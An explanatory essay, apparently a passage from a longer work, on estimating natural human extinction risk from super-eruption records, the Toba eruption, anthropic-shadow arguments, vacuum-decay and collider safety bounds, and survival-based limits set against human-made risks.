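Researchers have to estimate the frequency of super-eruptions from deposits on Earth, and their results seem to differ widely. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites two estimates of the average interval between super-eruptions. One is 1.1 million years, from *The size and frequency of the largest explosive eruptions on Earth* (Mason, Pyle and Oppenheimer, 2004), and the other is 17,000 years, from Rougier and colleagues.

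Both studies define an eruption's magnitude as the base-10 logarithm of the erupted mass in kilograms, minus 7. A super-eruption has a magnitude of at least 8, which means it erupts at least 10^15 kilograms of material. That is about 400 cubic kilometres of dense rock, or roughly 1,000 cubic kilometres of loose ash and pumice.

However, the figure of 1.1 million years doesn't match the frequency in Mason and colleagues' abstract. They listed 42 super-eruptions in the past 36 million years and put the minimum frequency at about 1.4 per million years, or one every 714,000 years. Their highest estimate was one every 45,000 years, so their range just overlaps with the 95% range of 5,200 to 48,000 years in Rougier and colleagues' study.

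Rougier and colleagues began with 1,379 eruptions from the past 100,000 years. For each size class, they plotted the cumulative number of eruptions over time. If eruptions happen at a steady rate and the record is complete, the plot should be a straight line. A bend shows where the record becomes incomplete. For all but the largest eruptions, they kept mostly data from the past 2,000 years. They then fitted a smooth curve across all sizes, so that the better-recorded small eruptions helped determine the estimated rate of large ones.

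The record contained only four eruptions with magnitudes between 7.5 and 8.5, about a third of what the curve suggested. Rougier and colleagues inferred that up to eight more had yet to be identified. Some may already be in the database with magnitudes that are too low. For example, the estimated magnitude of the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini rose from 7.1 to 7.3 when geologists included the material inside the caldera.

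These corrections explain only part of the difference between the two studies. The known super-eruptions of the past 100,000 years are Toba and the Oruanui eruption in New Zealand, about 25,500 years ago. Without correction, two eruptions in 100,000 years give an average interval of 50,000 years, so the statistical model shortens the interval by a factor of about three. The larger drop, from 714,000 years to 50,000, comes from using a short, recent period.

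Under-recording probably explains much of that drop too. Over millions of years, deposits erode, get buried under later rock or become part of mountain belts. If only 42 super-eruptions happened in 36 million years, the chance of two or more in a given 100,000 years would be about 0.6%. But a rate of one every 17,000 years would mean about 2,100 eruptions over the same period, of which geologists would have found only 2%. The rate may also have changed, since Mason and colleagues found that the eruptions came in two pulses.

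Estimating the rate of larger eruptions from smaller ones may also be unreliable. Deligne, Coles and Sparks (2010), in *Recurrence rates of large explosive volcanic eruptions*, corrected the record of roughly the past 10,000 years for missing events and got robust results up to magnitude 7. When they extended their model beyond magnitude 8, it implied a maximum size well below that of known eruptions. They concluded that different mechanisms probably operate above magnitude 7. If so, a smooth curve across all sizes could give the wrong rate for super-eruptions, which makes the 17,000-year estimate less certain.

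The anthropic shadow could also explain the eight missing eruptions, because we could not observe a history in which an eruption had prevented our existence. For this effect to reduce the count from an expected 12 to four, each eruption would have needed a two-in-three chance of ending our lineage. The chance of surviving the whole 100,000 years would then have been about 1 in 3,000. Toba was larger than any eruption in this size class, so its effects on people are a good test of whether such eruptions were that deadly.

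### Did Toba nearly wipe out humanity?

In 1998, the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose proposed that Toba caused a volcanic winter and a severe bottleneck in the human population. Drawing on this work, Ćirković and colleagues wrote that the eruption might have left only about 1,000 people alive, and they described supervolcanism as "perhaps the single almost-realized existential catastrophe". Their account is consistent with a survival probability of 0.1 for humanity.

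Later evidence mostly contradicts it. Sediments from Lake Malawi showed no volcanic winter in East Africa, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cautioned that climate records averaged over decades could miss a short, severe one. Park, Lane and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-annual resolution evidence for limited impact of the 74-ka Toba eruption*, found a record detailed enough to show whether one occurred at a single site, Lake Chala, on the border between Kenya and Tanzania. The lake forms a dark layer of sediment in the wetter months and a light layer, made mostly of microscopic algae called diatoms, in the main dry season.

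Ash from Toba forms a layer 0.3 millimetres thick in the lake's sediment. The next dry season left an unusually thick band of diatoms compared with the centuries before, because cooling at the surface let the water mix more deeply and brought up nutrients. The effect ended within about 18 months, and similarly thick bands appear in later decades without an eruption. Park and colleagues estimate that the region cooled by about 0.5°C at most, and they rule out more than 1°C. They think Toba is unlikely to have significantly affected people in Africa, although places with thick ash, such as parts of India, may have suffered more.

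Archaeologists have found evidence that people in several regions lived through the Toba eruption. At sites in South Africa, communities thrived before and after it. John Kappelman and colleagues reported in 2024 that people in Ethiopia adapted by catching more fish as rivers shrank. In *Human occupation of northern India spans the Toba super-eruption ~74,000 years ago*, Clarkson, Harris and colleagues (2020) found evidence of people much closer to the volcano before and after the eruption.

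*Evidence from Buhais Rockshelter for human settlement in Arabia* (2026) suggests that Toba could have contributed to a local extinction in south-east Arabia. It describes a gap in the region's archaeological record between 80,000 and 60,000 years ago, with different stone tools before and after. But the gap covers 20,000 years, and other research points to generally hostile conditions in Arabia at that time, so the link to one eruption is weak.

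Genetic evidence from other great apes is particularly useful because the anthropic filter doesn't apply to them. Human observers must descend from people who survived the Toba eruption, but they could exist even if gorillas had died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that most great apes show no population bottleneck around the time of the eruption. Eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans are possible exceptions, and the orangutans lived on the same island as the volcano.

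If humans had only a one-in-ten chance of surviving an eruption (Q = 0.1), the survivors should usually find signs of a narrow escape, such as a collapse in human numbers and heavy losses among similar species. No study has measured Q directly, but the lack of clear signs suggests that 0.1 is much too low. If Q is 0.9 and the chance of an eruption is still even, the 2010 paper's formula gives an η of about 1.06 instead of 5.5.

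A low survival probability might be more realistic for flood basalts, vast outpourings of lava that last far longer than a single explosion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate that they occur about once every 20 to 30 million years and note that researchers have linked several to mass extinctions. The 2010 paper treated the volcanism at the end of the Permian, 251 million years ago, as the same type of hazard as Toba. But that was a flood basalt, so its death toll and frequency are little help in estimating those of an eruption like Toba.

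## Limits drawn from how long we have survived

Counting craters or ash layers gives the rate of one hazard at a time and misses undiscovered hazards. How long the Earth and humanity have lasted can set a limit on the rates of many hazards at once. The two main calculations of this kind include precautions against the anthropic shadow, but Thomas argues that these were unnecessary.

### A planet that formed late

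In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom set a limit on the rate of sterilizing events, which permanently end life on a planet. They didn't count the Earth's four billion years of life as evidence, because they held that however common such events were, observers would find themselves on a planet that had escaped them.

The argument begins with objects whose destruction would have left the Earth unharmed. If a neighbouring planet had collapsed into a black hole or turned into strange matter (a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself), astronomers would detect its gravity without seeing a planet. This has not happened to any planet from Mercury to Neptune in 4.6 billion years. The many stars older than 10 billion years are stronger evidence, because a star would capture the dangerous particles more easily than a planet would.

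This test does not work for vacuum decay, because the bubble of new vacuum would expand at the speed of light and nobody could see it destroy something else before it reached them. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date the Earth formed, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is relatively late. If sterilizing events were frequent, few regions would have lasted that long, and nearly all observers would live on planets that formed earlier.

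Let f(t) be the rate at which habitable planets form at time t after the Big Bang, and let τ (tau) be the mean time between sterilizing events in a given region. The chance that a region lasts until time t is e^(−t/τ). The birth dates that observers find for their planets therefore follow

f(t) e^(−t/τ)

rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody knows how long observers usually take to evolve, but this doesn't matter. An extra wait of s years multiplies the chance of survival by e^(−s/τ), whenever the planet formed, so the factor disappears in the rescaling.

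Tegmark and Bostrom took f(t) from a model of planet formation and calculated what share of observers would find that their planet formed as late as the Earth did. If τ were 2.5 billion years, only 5% would, so they concluded with 95% confidence that τ is longer than that. By the same reasoning, τ is above 1.6 billion years at 99% confidence and above 1.1 billion years at 99.9%. They thought that the assumptions about planet formation could change these results by about 20%.

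Thomas replies that survival alone gives a stricter limit. Vacuum decay in our region at any time since the Big Bang, 13.7 billion years ago, would have prevented the Earth from forming or destroyed it. The chance of avoiding this is e^(−13.7/τ), with τ in billions of years, and it drops below 5% if τ is less than about 4.5 billion years. The same formula gives limits at the other two confidence levels:

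| Confidence | Limit on τ from the Earth's late formation | Limit on τ from survival |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 billion years | 4.5 billion years |
| 99% | 1.6 billion years | 3.0 billion years |
| 99.9% | 1.1 billion years | 2.0 billion years |

The late-formation limits are weaker because they assume that observers evolved and use only the additional evidence from the date the Earth formed. Anyone who still rejects survival as evidence can use these limits instead.

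### Cosmic rays and colliders

The dispute matters in practice because physicists have used the survival of the universe to argue that particle colliders are safe. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked whether a future accelerator could trigger vacuum decay. Hut recalls in *Vacuum Stability* that they found no need to worry, because many cosmic rays had already collided within our past light cone, the region from which light could have reached us. Some of those collisions had about 100 million times the energy of laboratory collisions.

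The *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a safety report for a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, used this argument and described our existence as evidence that no such decay had occurred. Ćirković and colleagues objected that this ignores the anthropic shadow. They made the same objection to the *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), which covered the Large Hadron Collider at CERN and appealed to how long the solar system has lasted.

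The critics accepted that nature produces far more of these collisions than any collider. But this shows that a collider's added risk is small only if the natural risk, which is unknown, is also small. Tegmark and Bostrom assumed, following the Brookhaven report, that nature would trigger a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as a collider. If natural disasters happened every 10,000 years, a collider could add a risk of up to 1 in 10 million per year. With their limit of one natural disaster per billion years, the added risk is at most 1 in a trillion per year.

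If Thomas is right, Hut and Rees were justified in their inference from the start. The objection also does not apply to the part of the CERN review's argument that relied on astronomical bodies in general withstanding cosmic rays, because we could have observed a star destroyed by a black hole or strange matter.

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) treated the neglect of the anthropic shadow as a flaw, and noted that the Brookhaven collider had run for five years before anyone spotted the flaw. On Thomas's account, the omission was harmless. But their main point, that a calculated risk is the actual risk only if the argument behind it is sound, also applies to the figure of 1 in a trillion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The overall risk is then about 1 in a million, however small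 the calculated figure.

An argument from particle physics, which doesn't rely on our survival, reduces that worry. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculated that triggering the decay would take about 1,000 overlapping Higgs bosons. A high-energy collision is so unlikely to produce this arrangement that decay is hardly more probable than it would be without the collision.

### Two hundred thousand years of humans

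A limit on sterilizing events says nothing about disasters that would kill every human but spare other life. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore estimated the natural extinction rate, μ (mu), which is the yearly chance that humanity dies out from all non-human causes together. If μ is constant, the chance of lasting t years is

e^(−μt)

This is also the likelihood of any proposed value of μ, given that humans have lasted t years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared each value with a baseline of 1 in 100 million per year, at which humans would almost certainly have survived this long. Their limits depend on when the human record begins and on how improbable a rate must make our survival before they reject it:

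| Start of the record | Length | Rate that makes survival a tenth as probable as the baseline | Rate that makes it a millionth as probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* (fossils from Ethiopia) | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 per year | 1 in 14,000 per year |
| *Homo sapiens* (fossils from Morocco) | 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 years | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
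| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The evidence is overwhelming against a rate above 1 in 14,000 but modest against a rate above 1 in 87,000. The probability that the true rate is below 1 in 87,000 also depends on the prior, so a relative likelihood of a tenth doesn't mean that this probability is 90%.

### How long it takes to become observers

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that observers might be bound to find a long record. Before people could study their own past, they needed language, writing, science or some other advance. If that always takes a long time, a long history is no sign of safety. The team recalculated the likelihoods on the assumption that humans had survived long enough to become observers, using four models of how this happens:

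- one chance step, equally likely in every year
- one chance step that grows more likely over time, perhaps as populations grow
- several chance steps in sequence
- a fixed wait, with no element of chance

The single-step model changes the limits by less than a factor of two. The correction is largest when the step is extremely unlikely in any given year, and the adjusted likelihood then approaches (1 + μt) e^(−μt). In that case, the 1 in 87,000 limit becomes about 1 in 51,000, and the 1 in 14,000 limit becomes about 1 in 12,000.

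The selection effect is small because, when extinction is frequent, the only species that become observers do so early. Suppose that human species typically died out within 1,000 years, and that becoming observers would take a million years on average without extinction. The few species that became observers would typically do so after about 1,000 years, so a history of 200,000 years is still strong evidence against such a high extinction rate.

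The limits fail only if early observers are almost impossible. With a fixed wait of w years before observers can appear, the adjusted likelihood is e^(−μ(t − w)). If w is the full 200,000 years, this equals 1 for every extinction rate μ, so our survival doesn't rule out any rate. The second and third models come close to this only with extreme settings. For survivors to expect a record of 200,000 years at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, the yearly chance of becoming observers would have to rise with the thirteenth power of time.

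Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider it implausible that observers could appear only after a fixed wait. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, they put the chance of surviving for 200,000 years at 1 in 200 million. (The correct figure is e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million.) They argue that anyone who accepts that we might have been this lucky should also accept that observers might have appeared early by luck, because it would be overconfident to give early observers an even smaller chance. The corrected figure slightly strengthens their argument, since rejecting it would mean putting the chance of early observers below 1 in 485 million.

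Archaeology also suggests that the timing was flexible. Modern behaviour such as symbolic art became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago.

Thomas thinks that no correction is necessary even if the wait was fixed. The adjusted likelihood assumes that humans survived long enough to become observers, and so throws away what this fact reveals about μ. Our full evidence is that humans have survived to the present and became observers along the way. If F is the chance that humans who last this long will have become observers by now, the likelihood of that evidence is

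F × e^(−μt)

F depends on how human abilities develop, not on the rate of natural disasters, so it multiplies the likelihood of every value of μ by the same amount and leaves the original limits unchanged. If scientists found that observers always take 200,000 years to appear, they would have another way of knowing that our ancestors survived for 200,000 years. This is the same cancellation argument, applied to the age of a species instead of a count of eruptions. Unless the time observers take to appear was nearly fixed, the two methods give similar limits anyway.

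### Frequency and lethality

The natural extinction rate combines how often disasters happen with how deadly they are. If a hazard strikes λ (lambda) times per year on average, and humanity survives each strike with probability Q, the chance of lasting t years is

e^(−λ(1 − Q)t)

Take the estimate of one super-eruption every 17,000 years, which implies about 12 in 200,000 years. If Q is 0.1, as in the 2010 paper's Toba example, humanity would have had only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of lasting this long. The table compares other values of Q, along with the much lower eruption rate of one every 714,000 years:

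| Chance of surviving each eruption (Q) | Chance of lasting 200,000 years, one eruption per 17,000 years | Same chance, one eruption per 714,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0025% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 0.28% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 31% | 97% |
| 0.99 | 89% | 99.7% |

Our survival is therefore strong evidence against eruptions being both frequent and very deadly, but not against their being frequent. If eruptions happen every 17,000 years, Q must be at least 0.8 to stay within the 1 in 87,000 limit, which fits the evidence that Toba did little harm to people in Africa. If they happen only every 714,000 years, the limit doesn't restrict Q.

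One super-eruption every 17,000 years is slightly below Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' limit of 1 in 14,000 per year, not above it as they write, though it is well above 1 in 87,000. They rightly add that most eruptions of this size need not threaten extinction, so the frequency of such eruptions alone couldn't refute the limit.

They also compared their limits with the extinction rates of other species, which human survival is much less likely to distort. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 556,000 per year for each species. A typical hominin species lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 years after a correction for gaps. Mass extinctions have been rarer still, at about one every 30 million years even on a broad count that includes 18 of them.

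These rates are well within the limits based on *Homo sapiens*, but they support the 1 in 870,000 limit less strongly because the highest mammal rate exceeds it. That limit also applies to the whole genus. Other species of *Homo* lived on when *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* died out, but today *Homo sapiens* is the only surviving species.

### Natural and human-made risk

Estimates of existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, usually cover a century. The annual limits of 1 in 14,000, 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 870,000 are about 0.7%, 0.11% and 0.011% per century. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of Snyder-Beattie's co-authors, used the same reasoning in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. According to a *Summary of The Precipice*, natural extinction risk is extremely likely to be below 0.34% per century because *Homo sapiens* has survived for 2,000 centuries,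 and the best guess is below 0.05%. If the risk were 0.34%, humans would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving this long, so this limit uses a less demanding standard than the 0.7% limit.

Ord's estimate of the total natural risk is lower. He said in an interview that it can't be much higher than about 1 in 10,000 per century (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*). The age of *Homo sapiens* alone doesn't establish this, but the age of the genus gives a limit of about 1 in 8,700, which is close. If only events on the scale of the five great mass extinctions could kill everyone, the risk would be nearer to one in a million per century. Ord cautions that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low (*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*).

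Super-eruptions account for most of the total natural risk. The introduction to the interview puts their chance of causing a civilization-threatening catastrophe at 100 times that of asteroids and comets combined. According to the summary of Ord's book, most of the existential risk from eruptions comes from the possibility that crops fail, billions of people starve, and civilization permanently collapses. The survival record is a poor guide to that danger because it shows only that some people survived every past disaster.

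Baum's main criticism in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) is that the population threatened by natural hazards has changed completely, even though the hazards themselves have probably stayed roughly constant. Civilization has existed for only about 10,000 years, and nobody has seen how a modern global economy would cope with an eruption like Toba. Baum argues that a collapse could matter almost as much as extinction if the survivors never recovered. His criticism leaves the limits on extinction risk from an overwhelming impact largely intact, but it greatly weakens the case for dismissing natural risks altogether.

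Modern conditions could also make a natural hazard more likely to cause extinction. A warning system might mistake an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack, or air travel might spread a disease that would once have stayed in one region. The limits still partly apply in such cases. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for a natural disease to pose a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction per year, modern conditions must have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 under their strictest limit.

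The review *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) places natural pandemics among the threats linked to human activity, because human behaviour largely determines how they spread. For other natural risks, it cites the 1 in 870,000 limit and Baum's warning, but doesn't mention that this limit uses the weaker standard of evidence. At the standard of near certainty, the two million years that *Homo* has survived support a limit of only 1 in 140,000.

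None of these limits covers nuclear war, engineered diseases or other dangers that our ancestors never faced. The same formula, applied to the 81 years since the first nuclear weapon, gives a limit of about 1 in 35 per year, even at the weaker standard. This limit is too loose to rule out a high risk, but it isn't evidence of one.

The argument that human-made risks are larger therefore has to rest on evidence about those risks. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and one in two. If only one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, the extinction risk that year would still have been more than four times their limit of 1 in 14,000. The one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption, and estimating other human-made risks requires even more guesswork. Ord put the chance of an engineered pandemic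 causing an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 30, and the total from all sources at 1 in 6. That total is more than 1,000 times his figure for natural risks, and nearly all of it is based on judgement instead of a long record of survival.
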